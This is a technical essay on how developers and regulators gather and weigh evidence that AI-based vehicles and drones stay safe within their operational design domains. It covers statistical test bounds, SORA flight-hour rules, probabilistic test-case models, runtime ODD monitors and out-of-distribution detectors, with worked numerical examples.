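Suppose an ODD has ten attributes, such as rainfall, lighting and road type, and engineers divide each into five bands. The bands combine into 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 cells. Running one ten-second simulated test in each cell would take a single computer about three years, or 1,000 computers a little over a day. Real test drives in every cell would be impossible. With 20 attributes there would be about 95 trillion cells, and even simulating them all would be impossible. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable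 ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing methods for demonstrating coverage work poorly for domains with many parameters.

Engineers who test conventional software often settle for covering every pair of values. The ten attributes form 45 pairs with 25 combinations of values each, or 1,125 combinations in total. Each test covers 45 combinations, so at least 25 tests are needed, and a few dozen are normally enough. These tests find any fault that two attributes are enough to trigger, but they could easily miss a failure that needs low sun, a wet road and a pedestrian in dark clothes together. A developer can truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs after testing less than 0.001% of the cells.

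A coverage percentage means little unless the developer states what it is a percentage of. Suppose a fleet has made 100,000 recordings, each within one cell. They cover at most about 1% of the 9,765,625 cells, but those cells may account for nearly all of the fleet's operation. If 2,000 of the recordings are each the only one in their cell, the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, predicts that about 2,000/100,000 = 2% of future operation will fall in cells with no recording. This figure is more useful to a regulator than the share of cells covered, although the uncovered 2% may contain most of the danger.

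Other measures track what happens inside the model. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units that the tests activate, much as code coverage is the share of program lines that conventional tests execute. Felderer's *Testing the Untestable* cites a 2020 study that found no strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and defect detection. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that the tests have covered the ODD.

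*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) concludes that developers must limit the test data while still covering the critical inputs. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which inputs are critical before testing them.

### Scenarios

Many failures depend on events as well as conditions. In scenario-based testing, engineers describe an event in general terms, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. They then set a range for each of the event's parameters and choose exact values for each test.

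For example, suppose a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h takes half a second to react. On a dry road it brakes at 5 m/s² and stops in 11.1 m. On a wet road it brakes at 3 m/s² and needs 15.7 m. If a pedestrian steps out 13 m ahead, the vehicle stops in time only on the dry road. At 18 m it stops in time on both, so tests at that distance alone would not reveal the difference. Engineers therefore have to vary the distance until they find where the vehicle starts to fail.

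Scenarios also save time because the tester can skip uneventful hours. Suppose pedestrians step out in this way once in 500 hours of driving, and the vehicle passes 30,000 randomly varied simulations of the event. The test then supports a limit of 1 collision per 10,000 such events (calculated below), or 1 per 5 million hours of driving. Demonstrating the same limit by ordinary driving would take 15 million hours.

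That saving depends on the 500-hour figure. If pedestrians step out once every 50 hours, the collision rate could be ten times higher. The calculation also leaves out collisions from events nobody wrote down, which ordinary driving would include.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

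(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the system's failure probability is 1%, because a system with a higher failure probability would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The same calculation works for hours of operation if failures occur independently and at a constant rate.

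To show a rate of at most one failure per million hours, a developer needs about 3 million hours without a failure. That is 342 years of continuous driving for one vehicle, or about 3.4 years for 100 vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider the much stricter target for catastrophic failures in airliners, about one per billion hours. Even under their weaker standard of proof, in which n hours without a failure give an even chance of another n, the test would take around 115,000 years.

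Applying the bound to each cell separately also takes a lot of computing time. If each of the 9,765,625 cells needs 300 tests to establish a limit of 1%, the total is 2.9 billion tests. At ten seconds per test, 1,000 computers would need about 11 months. A 1% limit is far too loose for most safety functions, and establishing a limit of 0.1% would take ten times as long.

A system that meets the requirement can still fail such a test. One with a true failure probability of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A longer test that permits some failures gives it a much better chance of passing. According to a formula that Wiesbrock gives, about 3,130 trials, roughly ten times as many, are enough to accept this system 95% of the time and to reject one with a failure probability of 1% just as often.

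The choice of error rates matters as much as the number of tests. In an example from Wiesbrock and Großmann, a developer claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. Checking this claim takes 9,326 tests, of which at most 513 may fail. But these figures are for error rates of 20%, so a false claim could pass one time in five. A regulator would probably want lower error rates, which would require more tests.

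Under the simple model used here, a single failure raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a plan that allows for one failure needs about 58% more hours. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the number of tests becomes astronomical once failures occur, which is too pessimistic under this model. The repair usually adds more test hours than the failure itself, because a changed system may have to start again from zero.

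### Flight hours in SORA

SORA lets drone designers use this kind of evidence at the lower tiers. Britain's version, in the CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E*, sets the following minimum flight hours without a failure. Each SAIL has a corresponding permitted rate.

| SAIL | Permitted losses of control | Failure-free test hours |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 hours | 30 |
| II | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |
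| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |

The hours match the 3/n bound exactly. By the same rule, SAIL V would need 300,000 hours, which would take 100 drones just over a year if each flew eight hours a day. The CAA gives no figure for SAIL V and considers the method infeasible above that level.

SORA's target for people on the ground is one fatality per million flight hours, which would take about 3 million hours to demonstrate directly. A SAIL II operator needs only 300, because those hours just have to support a limit on how often control is lost. The rest of the safety argument depends on there being few people below the aircraft, and trouble-free flights over the test site can't correct an error in the population map.

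EU practice is similar at SAIL III. According to EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a presentation on the new version of SORA, operational experience can show compliance with the design objectives up to SAIL III. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets a nominal total of 3,000 flight hours, which the designer spreads across the test plan.

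To bring the test closer to real use, the CAA requires the designer's flights to cover the operator's whole intended envelope, including its limits and corners, and to use the same procedures, crew training and maintenance. The designer must also trigger some failures deliberately, because a parachute that opens only in an emergency would otherwise get almost no testing. After a loss of control, the designer must find the root cause and check whether the hours flown before any redesign still count.

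A large total of flight hours can miss failures caused by wear. If a hundred drones fly 30 hours each, the test reaches 3,000 hours but would not detect a motor that fails after 500. The CAA therefore expects life limits for parts that wear out, based on the longest service any drone in the test has completed.

As in the EU, an operator can also earn a higher tier through experience. In the CAA's example, an operator starts at SAIL II over areas with up to 500 people per km². After 3,000 hours without a loss of control, the CAA may approve flights at SAIL III over up to 5,000 people per km², provided the other operating conditions stay the same and the operator has dealt with any new hazards.

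For learned components, the most important part of the CAA's guidance is its warning that flight hours do not allow accurate analysis of some systems, such as software. The CAA says designers should analyse these systems by other means suited to the SAIL. Hours flown over farmland are also weak evidence of how a neural network will perform over a suburb.

### Weighting failures by how often conditions occur

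If engineers know the failure rate in each micro-ODD, they can calculate the overall rate. Let φᵢ be the share of operating time in cell i and fᵢ the failure rate there. Then

f = φ₁f₁ + φ₂f₂ + … + φₖfₖ.

The following invented vehicle has three cells.

| Condition | Share of hours | Failures per hour | Contribution to the total | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 7.6% |
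| Rain | 9% | 0.0001 | 0.000009 | 7.6% |
| Snow | 1% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 84.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.000118 | |

The vehicle fails about once in 8,500 hours, and about 85% of its failures happen in the 1% of hours with snow. If the manufacturer excludes snow from the ODD and the vehicle stays out of it, the rate falls to 0.000018/0.99 = 0.0000182 per hour, a 6.5-fold improvement without any change to the driving software. Halving the failure rate on dry roads would reduce the original overall rate by less than 4%.

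Ordinary test driving might not reveal the problem. In 3,000 randomly chosen hours, the vehicle would spend about 30 in snow and have a 70% chance of finishing the test without a failure. If it does, the 3/n bound gives a correct overall limit of 1 failure in 1,000 hours. The limit for snow alone is 3/30, or 1 failure in 10 hours, so a regulator who approves the vehicle for snow on this evidence knows little about how it drives there.

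Testers can reduce the number of tests they need by choosing the conditions themselves. The usual method, Neyman allocation, gives each cell a number of tests proportional to its frequency multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. If each test lasts an hour, snow would get about 21% of the tests instead of 1%, and estimating the overall failure rate to the same precision would take about a fifth as many tests. Testers have to estimate the failure rates first, usually from a small pilot test.

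Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend this method, but their printed formula uses the variance where it should use the standard deviation. This would assign about 85% of the tests to snow, leaving too few for the dry roads where the vehicle spends most of its time. The overall estimate would then be no more precise than one from purely random driving.

The weighted sum also assumes that one failure rate describes a whole cell. If the vehicle fails in snow mainly at night, the measured rate for "snow" depends on what share of the snow tests were run at night. Wiesbrock and Großmann call this assumption the uniformity hypothesis, and propose that engineers keep dividing a cell until they expect the same chance of failure everywhere in it. Wiesbrock admits that hardly anyone can do this systematically with realistic resources.

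### A probabilistic model of the ODD

The shares φᵢ are hard to obtain for millions of cells, and the attributes are rarely independent. Wiesbrock's report of September 2026 proposes a way to model them. Engineers start with an ontology, here a structured list of the objects and conditions in the ODD with their possible values. They then add probabilities to create what Wiesbrock calls a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON).

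Engineers first enter the frequency of each attribute value on its own, for example how often it snows in Germany, from weather records or other statistics. Next they describe how the attributes depend on each other. Some dependencies are logical, such as no snow in warm weather. Others are approximate, such as temperature rising towards midday, and engineers draw these as a curve with adjustable noise. An algorithm then looks for a joint distribution that keeps all the individual frequencies and follows the dependencies as closely as possible.

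Take an invented climate that is cold 40% of the time and has snow 10% of the time. If the two were independent, snow in warm weather would make up 0.6 × 0.1 = 6% of the test cases. The rule against warm snow moves that 6% into the cold:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Warm | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

Both totals stay the same, but it now snows in a quarter of cold hours instead of a tenth. In a set of 10,000 tests, this replaces 600 impossible cases with realistic ones. When each variable has only two values, a person can fill in the table by hand. The algorithm does the same for larger tables, where many distributions satisfy the totals and it selects the best fit.

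The software combines these tables into a Bayesian network, which stores the probability of each attribute given the ones it depends on. To generate a test, it draws a value for each attribute in turn, producing an abstract case such as a fast train on a curved track in rain. It then picks exact numbers, so "fast", defined as 50 to 150 km/h, might become 87 km/h. A simulator can then turn the case into images for the system under test.

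Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on a simplified railway. The model builds a line from three to seven sections of varying length and curvature, then adds weather, signals, a station, a forest and roads that cross the track. Sections tend to be short and sharply curved on urban lines, and long and gently curved on high-speed lines. The moving objects are less realistic, since every vehicle keeps a constant speed over each interval and cars do not slow down for the crossing. A test of collision avoidance would need vehicles that move more realistically.

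The model can also fix one attribute and draw the others conditional on it. Wiesbrock gives an invented example of a system that must miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average roughly meets the target, although the system misses dark-skinned people twice as often as allowed. Wiesbrock would set the target for each group and test it on cases drawn for that group.

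### Experiments with test selection

The 2026 report does not test a detector. Its experimental support comes from two small studies that Wiesbrock and Großmann described in 2024, and it identifies a trial on a real AI system as the next step.

In the first, the researchers tested an object detector on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. They compared randomly selected sets of images with sets that covered every combination of two, three or four attributes. The stricter the combinatorial rule, the less the selected images resembled the training data, and the combinatorial sets did not reproduce the accuracy the developer had reported.

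The second study used a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians, trained on a data set called PETA. The developer's accuracy was about 0.955. The researchers selected test images in five ways:

- with equal weight for every combination of attributes;
- with the frequency of each attribute taken from PETA;
- at random from PETA;
- with the frequency of each attribute estimated from public statistics and their own experience;
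- with those estimates plus dependencies between attributes.

Equal weighting gave an accuracy clearly different from the developer's. Using the frequencies of individual attributes brought it much closer, and it hardly mattered whether these came from PETA or from the estimates. Adding dependencies brought it closer still. *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (Grube, Massah and colleagues, 2024) likewise concluded that the statistics of the test data significantly influence the result.

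These experiments support modelling the frequencies, since even rough estimates beat equal weighting. But the researchers drew all five PETA test sets from the training data, so this experiment shows only that a good model of the frequencies can recover the developer's own figure, which came from similar data. Testing whether either figure predicts accuracy on a new street would require comparing it with failures in the field, preferably on images the network was not trained on.

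A PEON can still be useful before anyone has that evidence. Testers can assign old test results to its cells and weight them by the modelled frequencies, as with the cats and dogs. A regulator can also read the assumed share of snow and challenge it, which is difficult when the assumption is implicit in a folder of a million images.

### Searching for failures

Most random tests fall in conditions where the system works. Testers can instead look for the edge of the usable domain with a search that uses each result to decide where to test next. *AutoODD* (2025) describes a framework in which a language-model agent runs this search on a specialised model without access to its inner workings.

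In AutoODD, an agent uses software tools to generate test cases and records how the model being tested responds. AutoODD represents the cases as text and places similar descriptions close together on a map with far fewer dimensions than the original images. A statistical model estimates how likely failure is at each point on the map and how uncertain that estimate is, which the agent can use to decide where to test next. Regions with few predicted failures are candidates for the ODD.

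The researchers demonstrated AutoODD on models that read handwritten digits and on a camera-based system that detects other aircraft. They trained the digit models without certain digits, so they knew where the failures should be. This is a useful check on the method, but a missing digit is a large gap that is easy to describe in words. A text description may leave out the cause of a subtler failure, such as a faint pattern of sensor noise, and the map would then mix good and bad cases.

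A search does not produce a failure rate by itself. If an agent runs 100 tests and 40 fail, that does not mean the system fails 40% of the time, because the agent chose tests to find failures. The 3/n bound also does not apply when a search finds no failures, because the agent did not choose its tests at random from the operational profile. Developers can use a search to find regions where the system may fail, then run new random tests in each region to measure its failure rate.

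### Simulation, recordings, field hours and proof

Each kind of evidence supports D ⊆ R only under assumptions that the tests themselves cannot confirm.

| Evidence | What it can support | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Failure rates in rare or dangerous conditions | The simulator reproduces what causes failures, and its runs vary independently |
| Recorded data | Accuracy of perception on real images | The recordings resemble future use, and the developer counts related images as one trial |
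| Field hours | Failure rate of the whole system in actual use | Future conditions and the system itself stay the same, and failures occur independently |
| Formal proof | A stated property in every case the mathematical model covers | The model matches the real system and surroundings, and the property captures what safety requires |

A million simulated drives in snow show little about how a system handles real snow if the simulator never lets snow stick to the camera lens. Every run shares that error, so extra runs cannot average it out. Developers can check the simulator by repeating some of its tests on a real track, but matching results support the simulator's accuracy only for the conditions they repeated.

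Recorded data have a similar problem on a smaller scale, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical. Suppose a network makes no errors on 1,000 clips of 100 frames each. Counting every frame as a separate trial gives 100,000 trials and a limit of 0.00003. If the correlation between results within a clip is 0.5, a standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. This leaves about 1,980 effective trials and a limit of 0.0015, which is about 50 times higher. Recordings also cannot show what would have happened if the vehicle had braked earlier, because the other road users in the video do not react.

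Field hours avoid most of these problems, since the surroundings are real. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the sample must still follow the operational profile accurately and that the tester must recognise every failure. Testers also have to rule out effects that build up over time, such as a memory fault that appears only after weeks of use. A software update can invalidate earlier hours, a particular difficulty for companies that retrain their models every few months.

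A formal proof needs no sampling. For example, an engineer might prove that a controller never commands a speed above 30 km/h when the rain sensor reads more than 5 mm/h. The proof covers every such reading, including untested ones, but it doesn't show that the sensor is accurate. Properties of perception are hard even to state, because nobody has mathematically defined the set of images that contain a pedestrian. According to Wiesbrock and Großmann, the complexity and variety of possible inputs also limit formal methods to simple situations.

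Engineers can reduce the hours of testing needed by combining testing with proof and design review. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that a careful analysis has made assessors 95% confident that a system contains no faults. If the system then runs for n hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 10n without one is about 96%, even if any fault has the least favourable failure rate. Without the prior confidence, the chance would be 1 in 11, under the rule that gives an even chance of another n hours without a failure.

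They also propose building up the evidence in stages. If a new fleet will operate for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing can justify that year. If the fleet then completes the year without failure, that record helps justify the next one. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is well-founded prior confidence. The estimated risk is still higher for early users than for later ones.

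Bloomfield and Rushby think learned components do not qualify for this discount. The 95% has to come from understanding how the system works, which they consider infeasible for a neural network. A developer could accept a less reliable network by adding a conventional backup. If the network fails once in 1,000 hours and the backup misses one failure in 1,000, the combination would fail once in a million hours, provided the two fail independently. They may not, since thick fog could cause both to fail at once.

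## Detecting when a system leaves its domain

Planning alone can't always keep a system inside its ODD, because weather, traffic and road works change during a journey. The system therefore also needs a runtime monitor to check whether it is still inside its ODD, and a fallback that takes over when it isn't.

### From sensor reading to safe stop

The monitor has to sense a condition, estimate its true value and compare the estimate with the ODD limit. It must then act early enough for the system to reach a minimal risk condition. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2025) sets out a safety argument covering these steps for driverless lorries that travel between freight depots. Their ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snow. The developer has to show that the lorry classifies snowfall and road type correctly, that it recognises an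 exit from the ODD, and that this triggers a stopping manoeuvre. The template used as a starting point lacks the claim about triggering the manoeuvre, so the developer has to add it.

Simple errors can make sensing fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions software that confuses Celsius and Fahrenheit. A reading of 30°F is just below freezing, but a monitor that takes it for 30°C would not warn of ice. Monitors can also depend on data other than sensor readings, such as maps. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) calculates a drone's height by subtracting the terrain height on a map from the drone's satellite altitude. If the map puts the ground 10 m too high, a drone at 55 m appears to be at 45 m, inside its 50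 m limit.

Even a working sensor has some error, so the monitor needs a safety margin. The delivery vehicle from the earlier examples requires visibility of at least 100 m. Suppose its visibility sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 15 m. When the true visibility is exactly 100 m, the reading exceeds 125 m only 5% of the time, so 25 m is a reasonable margin for sensor error. If visibility falls by 2 m every second as the vehicle drives into fog, and the vehicle needs 15 seconds to confirm the reading and stop, the monitor needs another 30 m of margin. It should therefore trigger at 155 m. The vehicle then loses working time whenever visibility is between 100 and 155 m, although those conditions are inside its ODD.

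If a dense fog bank cuts visibility from 300 m to 50 m in two seconds, no practical margin is enough, and the vehicle has to stop outside its ODD. At 60 km/h, the braking figures used earlier give a stopping distance of 36 m on a dry road and 55 m on a wet one, so on the wet road the vehicle could hit an obstacle that it sees only at 50 m. The stopping function must therefore work in a wider range of conditions than the driving function, and the developer needs evidence that it does.

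### ODD monitors and out-of-distribution detectors

An ODD monitor checks whether the declared conditions hold, while an out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the model's training data. Some researchers call both "out-of-distribution detectors", which obscures the fact that either can raise an alarm without the other.

Torens and colleagues showed one such case with a drone that stood in for an air taxi. A neural network searched its camera images for people on the landing pad. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles within 10° of vertical. For one flight, the researchers stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so an ODD monitor that checked only height, speed and camera angle would have detected no violation. The blurred images were similar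 to normal ones in brightness, saturation and entropy, but had far fewer edges. Their edge scores were at most 0.01, while all other images scored at least 0.1, so a simple threshold would separate them.

An out-of-distribution detector can miss a departure from the ODD when the training data extend beyond the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find runways, using a public collection of synthetic images. About 36% of the training images showed aircraft outside the range of positions and angles the ODD allows for landing. The researchers removed those images. If a developer kept them, an aircraft approaching at a forbidden angle would trigger the ODD monitor but probably not the out-of-distribution detector, because the training data would include similar approaches.

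Each check can also catch problems that the other misses. An ODD monitor cannot check for volcanic ash if nobody included ash in the ODD, but an out-of-distribution detector might flag the images as unusual. If a vehicle crosses into a country where it has no approval, the roads may look ordinary, and only a check of its position would reveal the problem.

### Measured detection and false alarms

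Torens and colleagues recorded 6,993 images on 12 flights, with mannequins in place of people, and labelled a random sample of 587. Across all the flights, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. For the images taken inside the ODD, these figures rose to 87% and 96%. This is good evidence that the limits matter, although some of the flights were far outside them, at a height of 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45°. A drone at 52 m would probably show a much smaller difference. The network still missed 13% of the mannequins inside the ODD, and no ODD monitor could correct those misses.

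Dario and colleagues compared three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the network's training data. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles. The out-of-distribution detector checked four image properties, such as brightness. The model-scope monitor compared values inside the network with those the network had produced for correct detections during training. The percentages in the first two columns are calculated from the published results.

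| Monitor | Share of errors caught | Share of correct results rejected | Images with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD monitor | 23% | 20% | 15.6% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 20% | 19% | 16.1% |
| Model-scope monitor | 20% | 8% | 16.2% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 10.5% |

Together, the monitors halved the number of uncaught errors, but mostly by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have reduced uncaught errors to 12.0%. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. The ODD monitor alone was hardly better than chance, because the network did almost as well just outside the permitted positions as inside them. Such a monitor can still be useful because it keeps the system within the conditions for which the developer has evidence, but a regulator should not assume that it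 also catches the system's mistakes.

They also added blur, noise, fog and excess brightness to the images. The ODD excludes fog, but the ODD monitor had no weather data and could not have detected it. In the heaviest fog, the out-of-distribution detector caught 96% of the errors by rejecting nearly every image, which is the right response outside the ODD. It did much worse with a moderate blur like that of frosted glass. The network failed on 39% of those images, and the detector caught only 16% of the errors while rejecting 22% of the correct results.

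A general-purpose model that interprets images could check many conditions without separate training for each. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,320 photographs of 232 road features and conditions. With the best instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the labelled condition in about 73% of the images. Each photograph had only one label, so the test could not measure false alarms. In a second test, Gemini found 98% of easier, more common objects, but 29% of its detections were wrong. GPT-4o found 92%, and 18% of its detections were wrong.

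Ünal and colleagues judge 73% too low for a vehicle's onboard monitor, where a missed condition could let the system start when it shouldn't. They consider it good enough to help people survey a route in advance. Both models are now old. Newer ones may do considerably better, but they would need the same two measurements before anyone could rely on them.

### Combining uncertainty with causal risk

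A fixed boundary treats visibility of 99 m and 20 m the same. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) instead calculates a confidence score that changes with the conditions. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. A neural network looks for obstacles and triggers the emergency brake.

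The engineers first list what the car must be able to do, such as detecting an obstacle, and which conditions affect each ability. They then take a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian hidden behind another object, and trace the events that lead to it and follow from it. Fog, low sun or poor lighting can prevent detection, and a wet surface can delay braking. A fault tree uses AND and OR gates to connect these events to conditions that the car can measure. The engineers divide each condition into numerical bands. Fog has five, and the two worst are visibility of 60 to 244 m and below 60 m.

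The engineers next convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network, with a variable for each event. Experts supply the first probabilities and can revise them using simulations. Other variables represent how well the training data cover the relevant scenarios, how adequate the tests were and how uncertain the neural network is. The method estimates this uncertainty by running the neural network repeatedly with randomly chosen units switched off and measuring how much the answers vary. During operation, the car enters the current conditions into the Bayesian network, which returns a confidence score and its variance.

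A small invented case shows the calculation. Fog is present 10% of the time. The fog sensor alarms in 90% of foggy moments and 5% of clear ones. The neural network detects a pedestrian with a probability of 0.80 in fog and 0.99 in clear air. After an alarm, the probability of fog is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045) = 0.667, and confidence in detection is

0.667 × 0.80 + 0.333 × 0.99 = 0.863.

Without an alarm, the probability of fog is about 0.012, so confidence is 0.988. Confidence therefore reflects both the weather and the sensor's unreliability. A designer still has to decide how low confidence may fall before the car stops.

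Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in the driving simulator CARLA, where the score updated as a script changed the weather. They do not report how often a low score preceded a failure, how often it was a false alarm, or whether a simpler monitor would have worked as well. The demonstration shows that the score can be calculated while the car is moving, but not that it is accurate.

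The method can also adjust the ODD's limits by learning rules from simulated journeys, and the published example shows why engineers should check those rules. When the other conditions are the same, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another permits speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. Both speeds are surprisingly high for a car park. The kind of logic solver that checks a written ODD for contradictions would find the conflict between the rules, but an engineer would have to judge whether the speeds make sense.

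### Missed exits and false alarms

Even a monitor with good detection figures can leave too much risk. Suppose a system is outside its ODD 1% of the time. Its monitor detects 95% of that time and gives false alarms for 2% of the time the system is inside its ODD. The table shows 10,000 hours of operation.

| | Outside the ODD | Inside the ODD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 hours | 198 hours | 293 hours |
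| No alarm | 5 hours | 9,702 hours | 9,707 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 9,900 hours | 10,000 hours |

The system is actually outside its ODD for only about a third (95/293) of the time the alarm is on. The rest is false alarms, which make up the majority because the system spends 99 times as long inside the ODD as outside it.

If the system fails dangerously at a rate of 0.01 per hour outside the ODD, the missed time adds

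0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000005 failures per hour.

If time outside the operational design domain (ODD) would cause 100 failures per million hours of operation without a monitor, a monitor that catches 95% of that time would reduce the rate to five. That is still five times a target of one failure per million hours. Catching 99% would bring this contribution down to the target but leave no allowance for failures inside the ODD.

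The operator could instead reduce the time outside the domain to 0.2%, for example by cancelling more journeys in bad weather. The time that the original monitor misses would then add exactly one failure per million hours. But only about 9% of the alarm time would be genuine, and the people responding might stop taking the alarms seriously.

False alarms can be dangerous because, as Ünal and colleagues point out, an unnecessary fallback is a hazard in dense traffic. If each false alarm in the example lasts six minutes and makes the vehicle stop, there are 1,980 unnecessary stops in 10,000 hours. If one stop in 10,000 causes a dangerous failure, these stops add about 20 dangerous failures per million hours, four times as many as the missed exits cause. Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore increase the total risk.

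### Where the system stops

A minimal risk condition is not always safe, even if the vehicle has stopped as planned. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that such a condition does not qualify as a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold. For example, a car that has stopped on a level crossing is in the path of the next train.

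For this reason, *Automated vehicles* (2026) suggests that the ODD should exclude places where stopping would be too dangerous, even if the vehicle can drive through them. For example, a developer could let the vehicle enter a narrow tunnel only when it has good reason to expect to reach the other end. If the vehicle stops inside, the human operator may have to either leave it in a traffic lane or move it outside its ODD, and neither is acceptable.

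According to Torens and colleagues, if an air taxi's detector wrongly reports a person on the landing pad, the aircraft could hover and check again, ask a pilot for help or fly to another pad. These options work for a single false alarm, but hovering uses energy, and there may not be enough alternative pads if detectors at several sites raise false alarms at once. A developer who tests one aircraft at a time would not discover the shortage of pads.

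### Temporary restrictions

The system doesn't always have to stop. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which ODD monitors trigger reduced operation before the vehicle reaches its limits. If the delivery vehicle's rain sensor fails, for instance, the vehicle can no longer detect whether rainfall is above 5 mm/h, the point at which its speed limit drops to 30 km/h. It can slow to 30 km/h and rely on a weather service to confirm that rainfall is below the absolute limit of 10 mm/h. In effect, it operates within a smaller ODD until someone repairs the sensor.

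Returning to full operation needs a separate threshold. If the vehicle stopped whenever visibility fell below 155 m and restarted as soon as it rose above that, small fluctuations in the reading would make it stop and start repeatedly. Requiring at least 180 m for a minute before restarting would prevent most of this. Torens and colleagues also ask whether a learned component should be allowed to resume after the monitor has switched it off. If it isn't, a single false alarm could end the mission.

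A manufacturer can restrict the ODD of a whole fleet in the same way. Loba and colleagues propose tracking how often the lorries fail to detect heavy snow. If the rate is too high, the manufacturer can narrow the ODD or change the sensors. A missed snowfall triggers no alarm, so it will not appear in the lorry's alarm log. The manufacturer needs an independent record, such as data from roadside weather stations.

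### Assurance for the monitor and fallback

When a developer uses a monitor to justify a larger ODD or a less reliable learned component, safety depends on the monitor, so the evidence for the monitor and fallback must be in proportion to the risk they are meant to control. EASA already requires this of conventional equipment that catches a neural network's errors. Torens and colleagues describe an aviation standard, ASTM F3269, for systems in which a monitor switches from a complex function to a simpler recovery function. They criticise it for not explaining how to assign assurance levels to these parts.

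The monitor should also be independent of the component it checks. If both use the same camera, dirt on the lens could make the component miss a pedestrian and the monitor overestimate visibility. A drone's separate flight termination system is independent in this way.

Testing a monitor can take much less time than testing the whole system. In the worked example, if each departure from the ODD lasts 15 minutes, there are 400 departures in 10,000 hours. By the 3/n bound, detecting 300 independent departures without a miss would support an upper limit of 1% on the share of departures missed. That takes about 7,500 hours of ordinary operation, or less if testers stage the departures. Demonstrating the one-in-a-million target directly takes 3 million hours. The shorter test is valid only if the test departures resemble real ones. Detecting 300 gradual snowfalls, for example, would be little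 evidence that the monitor can detect sudden fog.

Some conditions are difficult or impossible to sense in time. For example, a vehicle may not detect black ice until its wheels slip. A developer can use a substitute, such as treating every road below 2°C as icy, but this excludes many dry roads and may miss an icy bridge that is colder than the air around the sensor. If there is no good substitute, the developer has to show that the system performs acceptably in the condition or rely on the operator to avoid it. An ODD limit that nobody can check should not lower the assurance tier.

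A learned monitor may detect conditions that simple rules cannot. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes monitors that learn to predict from a series of observations whether a system is about to leave its ODD, which could give the system more time to stop. But a learned monitor also works only in certain conditions, and so would a second one added to check it. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their comparison partly because a learned detector would need its own ODD.

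For the limits that matter most, developers can avoid this regress by relying on simple checks of quantities such as position, speed and measured rainfall. Dario and colleagues note that engineers can verify and certify monitors based on such rules. A learned monitor can add warnings, but the developer should not count on it to meet the failure target without separate evidence that it works both inside and outside the ODD. That evidence is hard to collect because the monitor matters most in conditions the developer did not plan for.

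## Why learned behaviour can fail inside a correctly declared domain

An ODD monitor raises no alarm while the declared conditions hold, even if the system is failing. The landing-pad drone, for example, missed 13% of the mannequins inside its ODD. Such failures come from a mismatch between the ODD and the learned component it is supposed to describe.

### Attributes and inputs

People define an ODD by attributes such as rainfall, road type and time of day, but a camera network receives pixels and responds to whatever patterns in them reduced its errors during training. Two images can have identical attributes and still differ in almost every pixel. An ODD with ten attributes of five bands each has 9,765,625 cells, so 24 bits can identify any one of them, whereas a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels takes 80,000 bits.

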